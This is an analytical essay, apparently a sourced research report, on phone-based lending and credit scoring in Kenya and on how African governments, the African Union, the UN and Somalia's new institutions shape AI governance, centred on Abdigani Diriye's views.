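The best evidence for phone-based lending comes from M-Shwari. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* summarises earlier research which found that 34% of eligible Kenyans took up its loans. Access to the loans made households about 6 percentage points less likely to go without essential spending after a loss of income. The loans added to other borrowing rather than replacing it. This supports Diriye's view that access to credit matters to poor households. But helping a household through a loss of income is a smaller benefit than the one implied by his claim that exclusion stops millions of people from "forging a path out of poverty".

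Phone-based lending can harm borrowers. Mwesigwa and colleagues report that 32% of Kenyan adults borrow from mobile money providers, and that critics have accused digital lenders of charging more than 100% interest a year, shaming debtors in public and violating their privacy. Defaults on digital loans have reached 40%. By 2020 lenders had reported more than 2.6 million people to Kenya's credit bureaus for bad debts, and about 390,000 of them (15%) owed less than $2. The reports gave these people a credit history, which Diriye wanted, but could also make it harder for them to borrow again.

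Lenders can fairly reply that annual rates make very short loans look worse than they are. Twiga's retailers paid 1% for four days or 2% for eight, which comes to about 91% a year before compounding, but the charge on an eight-day loan of $30 is only 60 cents. A kiosk owner who sells the extra stock within the week may profit from the loan. The charge becomes a burden when people borrow repeatedly for school fees or food, which don't generate income to repay the loan, and some Kenyans take out one digital loan to pay off another.

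Lenders also argue that better scoring lets them reach people whom banks overlook. Singhal and ElShazly found, in data from more than a million loan applications to Eshandi, that women scored slightly higher than men and were more likely to get repeat loans. This is good evidence that many women without a formal credit history are reliable customers, but weaker evidence that the loans make them better off, since a person can repay a loan by cutting back on something else. The IFC also invests in financial companies of this kind, so it has an interest in their success.

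Better scoring may not be enough to prevent defaults. Kenya's government set up a digital loan scheme, the Hustler Fund, in 2022 and publicised its use of credit scores. More than 68% of the fund's lending has gone bad, the highest rate in the country.

Privacy is a harder problem for the lenders because they keep wanting more data. Many of the people Mwesigwa and colleagues interviewed thought the best source available was "SMS scraping", in which software reads the text messages on an applicant's phone. The head of one start-up said that in countries like Kenya text messages hold people's fullest financial records, since every mobile payment produces one. She is probably right, but the messages also cover health spending and much else that a lender doesn't need to know. According to Singhal and ElShazly, women who share a phone face a further risk, because a model may score them using records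 that are partly someone else's.

Lenders may not need so much data. Mwesigwa and colleagues cite a study of a Rwandan phone company which found that a model using only airtime purchases performed about as well as one using far more intrusive data. If that holds elsewhere, much of the loss of privacy is avoidable, and a regulator could limit what lenders collect without shutting out the people Diriye wanted to reach.

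Kenya passed a Data Protection Act in 2019, three years after IBM built its system, and set up a commissioner to hear complaints. Later research still found gaps in how companies share customers' data with third parties. Singhal and ElShazly say that some firms describe their credit scores as analytics services to avoid scrutiny. A white-labelled system such as IBM's makes oversight harder because one company builds the model, another supplies the phone records and a third decides whether to lend.

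## Whether Africans adopt AI or help to shape and govern it

Web and news searches found nothing by Diriye on who should oversee systems such as IBM's credit score, or more generally on AI rules, technical standards and the role of governments. One of his papers or recorded talks may contain a remark on these subjects.

Search results for Abdigani Diriye include a report by the Somali state news agency, SONNA, about a different man, Ahmed Osman Diriye. SONNA reported that Ahmed Osman Diriye, Somalia's deputy communications minister, gave a speech on digital laws and AI at UNESCO's forum on the ethics of AI in Bangkok.

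### His record on governance

In an interview with Amazon Science, Abdigani Diriye said he was "awed" by how African countries had "tailored science and technology to meet their unique needs". He ended by saying that "technology can be shaped to help us meet those aspirations", but did not say who should shape it, which could be a company's engineers, its customers or a ministry.

Governments appear in Diriye's record mostly as customers and partners. He said IBM's credit-scoring system was available to government institutions as well as banks, but did not name any. He also did not discuss two effects of buying such a system. A government can write conditions into the contract, such as a right to inspect the model, but it has a conflict of interest if it then has to regulate a score it relies on for its own lending.

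Diriye comes closest to a governance idea in his Next Einstein Forum profile, which describes his hope of helping people use the data they generate to obtain services. If borrowers could decide which lenders saw their phone records, the few companies that now hold those records would lose some power. But the profile describes "techniques and platforms" and doesn't mention a legal right to the data, and people can use only the records that a phone company agrees to release.

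According to Koba, Diriye also had one advisory role close to policy, as a member of the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Innovation Ecosystems from August 2018 to November 2019. Koba is the only source for this, as the Forum's own profile of him does not mention it. The claim is probably right, since the dates are precise and the subject fits his work with start-ups.

The seat gave him little power. The World Economic Forum describes the councils as making recommendations to leaders and policymakers, who can ignore them. MENA Herald reported on a meeting in Dubai of more than 700 people in 38 councils. The innovation council wanted governments to set up laboratories with start-ups, develop people's skills and plan for the long term. Diriye had said similar things about Somalia in 2017, but the MENA Herald article names no members, so it is not evidence that he attended or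 helped write the recommendations.

His other posts are further from rule-making. He is a judge for the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering and a World Economic Forum Young Global Leader. He has also sat on programme committees, which choose the papers that research conferences accept. The committee work gives him some influence over research standards, but not over how banks or ministries use AI.

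### Three technologies he admired

Diriye's examples of technology suited to African needs were Muraadso, M-PESA and Rwanda's blood-delivery drones. They help distinguish local adaptation from local control, which his word "tailored" conflates. Local adaptation means changing a product to fit its users, while local control means having the power to decide its price, what happens to its data, or whether it continues.

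| | Built by | Owned by | Adapted by | Regulated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muraadso | Its founders | Owners not named in published accounts | Its founders | No account found |
| M-PESA in Kenya | Vodafone, a British company | Vodafone at first; since 2020 Safaricom and Vodacom | Kenyan users and Safaricom | Central Bank of Kenya |
| Blood drones in Rwanda | Zipline, an American company | Zipline | Zipline and Rwanda's health service | Rwanda's civil aviation authority |

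Muraadso is the clearest case of both. AFP's *At TEDGlobal* reported that it struggled as a purely online shop until its founders realised that Somali customers wanted to see and feel the goods. They opened physical stores, and by September 2017 they had half a dozen, with about a dozen employees. They did not need a foreign company's permission to change the business. But the business was also tiny, and the fact that opening stores saved it is little evidence of who could control complicated software.

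M-PESA is the example Diriye praised most warmly, but foreign involvement in it was much greater than he indicated. Vodafone developed it with British government aid, originally so that small borrowers could repay loans by phone. During the trial, Kenyans also used it to send money to each other, and Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone company, launched it for that purpose in 2007. So Kenyans did adapt M-PESA, and the way they used it changed its purpose.

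Control moved more slowly. The servers were in Germany until 2015, and Vodafone owned the brand and the underlying platform until 2020, when Safaricom and the South African company Vodacom bought them. Vodacom itself belongs mostly to Vodafone. Kenya's central bank supervised the service from the start, however, and the Kenyan state held a large stake in Safaricom, so Kenyans had a say in how it ran long before they owned the technology. (Diriye put M-PESA's users in Kenya at more than 40 million, which was closer to the total for all its African markets at the time.)

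Zipline began flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda in 2016, using drones it designed, under a contract with the government. The health service decides what it needs delivered, and the aviation authority decides whether and how the drones may fly. Although Rwanda could ground the drones immediately, it could not easily replace them, because Zipline owns the aircraft and their software. Hospitals that depend on quick deliveries would suffer if the company left or raised its prices.

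The Rwandan and Kenyan cases support Diriye's view that African countries can make good use of technology that others invented. They also show that a government can regulate a product it did not build. Neither case shows that the country could have kept the service going without its foreign supplier.

AI may be harder to adapt than M-PESA, a payment system that Kenyans put to a new use without changing its code. A loan applicant can do little about a score that disqualifies her, and a Somali speaker cannot make a voice assistant understand Somali by using it differently. Someone with access to the model or its training data has to make those changes, so adapting AI depends more on having control of it.

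### Birhane, Ndiaye and Ade-Ibijola

Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, gives the most critical account of imported AI in her 2020 essay *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*. She argues that Western companies build AI around their own interests and values, and that African countries import it with little scrutiny. She says these products suit African problems poorly, hold back local alternatives, and leave the continent dependent on foreign software and infrastructure. In her account, companies now gain control similar to what colonial governments took by force, but they do so by offering technical solutions to social problems.

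Her claim about fit can partly be tested, and the results will differ by product. The credit model that lost little accuracy when researchers moved it between two East African countries doesn't really test this claim, because the model was not Western. Her claim about dependence is harder to answer, because a product can work very well and still leave its users dependent, as Rwanda's drones do. M-PESA is mixed evidence on whether imports hold back local products. The local loan service M-Shwari runs on it, but Safaricom ended up with most of the data that rival lenders would need.

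Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a Senegalese AI expert, also uses the language of colonisation. In UN News' *AI expert warns of 'digital colonization' in Africa* (2024), he said the danger would arise if foreign companies kept feeding on African data without involving local actors. His warning does not rule out a role for foreign companies that involve them.

Much depends on what "involving" means. A company could hire Kenyans to label its data, employ African researchers to design the model, or share ownership of the finished product. IBM's Nairobi laboratory took the second approach, giving Diriye and his colleagues research jobs on African problems. This is good evidence that a foreign company can build African skills, but much weaker evidence that it will give Africans control, because the researchers worked for IBM and executives in New York could close the laboratory or change its priorities.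 Birhane's objection would still apply to such an arrangement, though Ndiaye's might not.

Abejide Ade-Ibijola, a professor of AI at the Johannesburg Business School, is more concerned with what Africa should do first. His advice is the title of a TechCabal interview, *We need to focus on catching up rather than leading* (2025), which puts Africa's share of the global AI market at 2.5%. With so small a share, Africa is likely to see quicker returns from copying what works than from competing to build the most advanced models. Birhane could reply that a country that catches up by using other people's systems may become more dependent on them.

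Ade-Ibijola's advice is about building technology and is not a call for African governments to put off making rules. In the same interview he warned that "we risk building technologies that widen the very inequalities" people hope to solve, which is, if anything, a reason to regulate early.

African countries can also help set the rules for AI before they have strong technical capacity. Kenya's central bank regulated M-PESA without writing its software, and Rwanda's aviation authority regulated drones without designing one. A regulator does need enough expertise to test what companies tell it, but testing takes far fewer resources than building. To check a simple credit model for unequal approval rates, it would need a few statisticians, an ordinary computer and, often hardest to get, the legal power to demand the data.

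Sidney (2026), in *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices*, rejects the common view that Africa is lagging, noting that governments already use data protection law, limits on automated decisions and procurement standards to control AI. He warns of "governance without power", or rules without the leverage to make companies obey. Few African states have turned their AI strategies into legislation, so his point applies mainly to general laws that also cover AI. Kenya's Data Protection Act is one such law, and the gaps in its enforcement support his concern.

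Small countries have particular trouble gaining leverage over large foreign companies, which can leave a small market more cheaply than they can rebuild a product for it. Leaving is harder when governments agree on the same demands, which is the best practical argument for acting through the African Union and the United Nations.

### What the African Union and the UN can decide

The African Union's ministers endorsed its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The strategy covers 2025 to 2030 and encourages members to write national strategies, train people and develop rules. It is not a treaty, so it can make national rules more alike only if governments choose to follow it. Before its adoption, the European think tank ECDPM recommended that countries use it as a blueprint, and expected South Africa and Namibia to move faster than most.

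Ndiaye helped with the drafting as an expert to the African Union, according to Global Issues' *AI Expert Warns of 'Digital Colonization' in Africa* (2024). In a later interview with Rutkowska in *A roadmap for AI sovereignty in Africa*, he set out steps towards a comprehensive African strategy and argued that AI could reduce hunger and improve lifelong education. Unlike Diriye's, his involvement in policy is direct and documented.

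Rwanda hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali in April 2025. The summit produced the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which proposed a $60 billion fund for African AI. The declaration has political weight but no legal force, and proposing a fund does not secure the money for it. It is better evidence of agreement among African governments about what they want than of their ability to pay for it.

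Africans have had some influence on the UN's AI institutions. Ndiaye and Birhane served on the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which in September 2024 recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. Ndiaye and Birhane helped to make these recommendations, but as two of about 40 members they cannot take much of the credit.

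The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, including researchers from several African countries. Members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The panel summarises evidence on AI's risks and benefits, and its mandate prevents it from telling governments what to do. African members can still affect which harms it examines. If no member asked how well speech software works in African languages, for instance, governments reading the panel's reports might never learn of the problem.

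The other new institution, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society. The General Assembly scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. It can identify common ground but cannot pass binding rules. African states make up 54 of the UN's 193 members, so their share of the vote there is far larger than their 2.5% share of the AI market, but the result does not bind companies.

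Tombe (2026) argues in *Priorities for Africa* that global governance is not enough for a continent that is highly exposed to AI's harms and has little influence, and calls for stronger regional and national responses. That seems right, because only national governments can license a lender, fine a company or refuse to buy its product.

### Somalia's summit and AI centre

Somalia has begun to set up its own institutions. In June 2026 its communications regulator held the country's second AI summit, a two-day event organised with the AI Somalia Community and two universities. The National Communications Authority (2026) said the summit covered public services, innovation and economic development. The education minister opened it, and allAfrica's *Somalia Hosts Second National Ai Summit to Drive Digital Transformation* (2026) reported that the summit aimed to encourage AI products suited to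 Somalia's needs. Neither account mentions a decision or a proposed law.

The Somali National Artificial Intelligence Centre followed in July. According to allAfrica's report of the launch, it is the country's first institution dedicated to AI research and development. Its work will include machine learning, robotics and AI ethics, and is also meant to inform policy. The centre can advise the government and train people, but nothing published gives it power to regulate.

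It isn't clear who runs the centre. The launch report presents it as part of Somali National University, while the National Communications Authority's *AI Center* page calls it a national initiative under the regulator. The difference matters because university researchers can criticise a regulator's decisions more freely if they do not work for it, although a centre inside the regulator might get its advice adopted more easily.

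The centre's work so far has mostly concerned training and discussion. Telecompaper's *Somali National AI Centre forms academy with Tabaarak ICT Solutions* reports that the centre signed an agreement with a private company to create an AI academy. In October it brought universities and technology companies together to discuss national priorities, according to Ali's *SNAIC Convenes Roundtable on Shaping Somalia’s AI Future* (2026). The regulator's published strategies, listed on the National Communications Authority's *Strategies & Foresight* page, include documents on 5G and emergency telecommunications but none on AI.

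In September, Somalia's finance minister, Bihi Iman Egeh, told a conference in Seoul that "Africa's ambition should not be limited to adopting artificial intelligence," as quoted in allAfrica's *Somalia Urges Investment in Digital Infrastructure At Korea-Africa Finance Forum* (2026). He then called for reliable energy, fibre-optic networks, data infrastructure and accountable financial institutions. These would help Somalis build AI, but African governments use the forum to look for foreign partners and finance, and whoever pays for a data centre may also want a say in how it is used.

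Somaliland governs itself, which complicates any national plan because rules made in Mogadishu have little practical force in Hargeisa. A Somali start-up working in both cities could face two sets of AI rules, or none.
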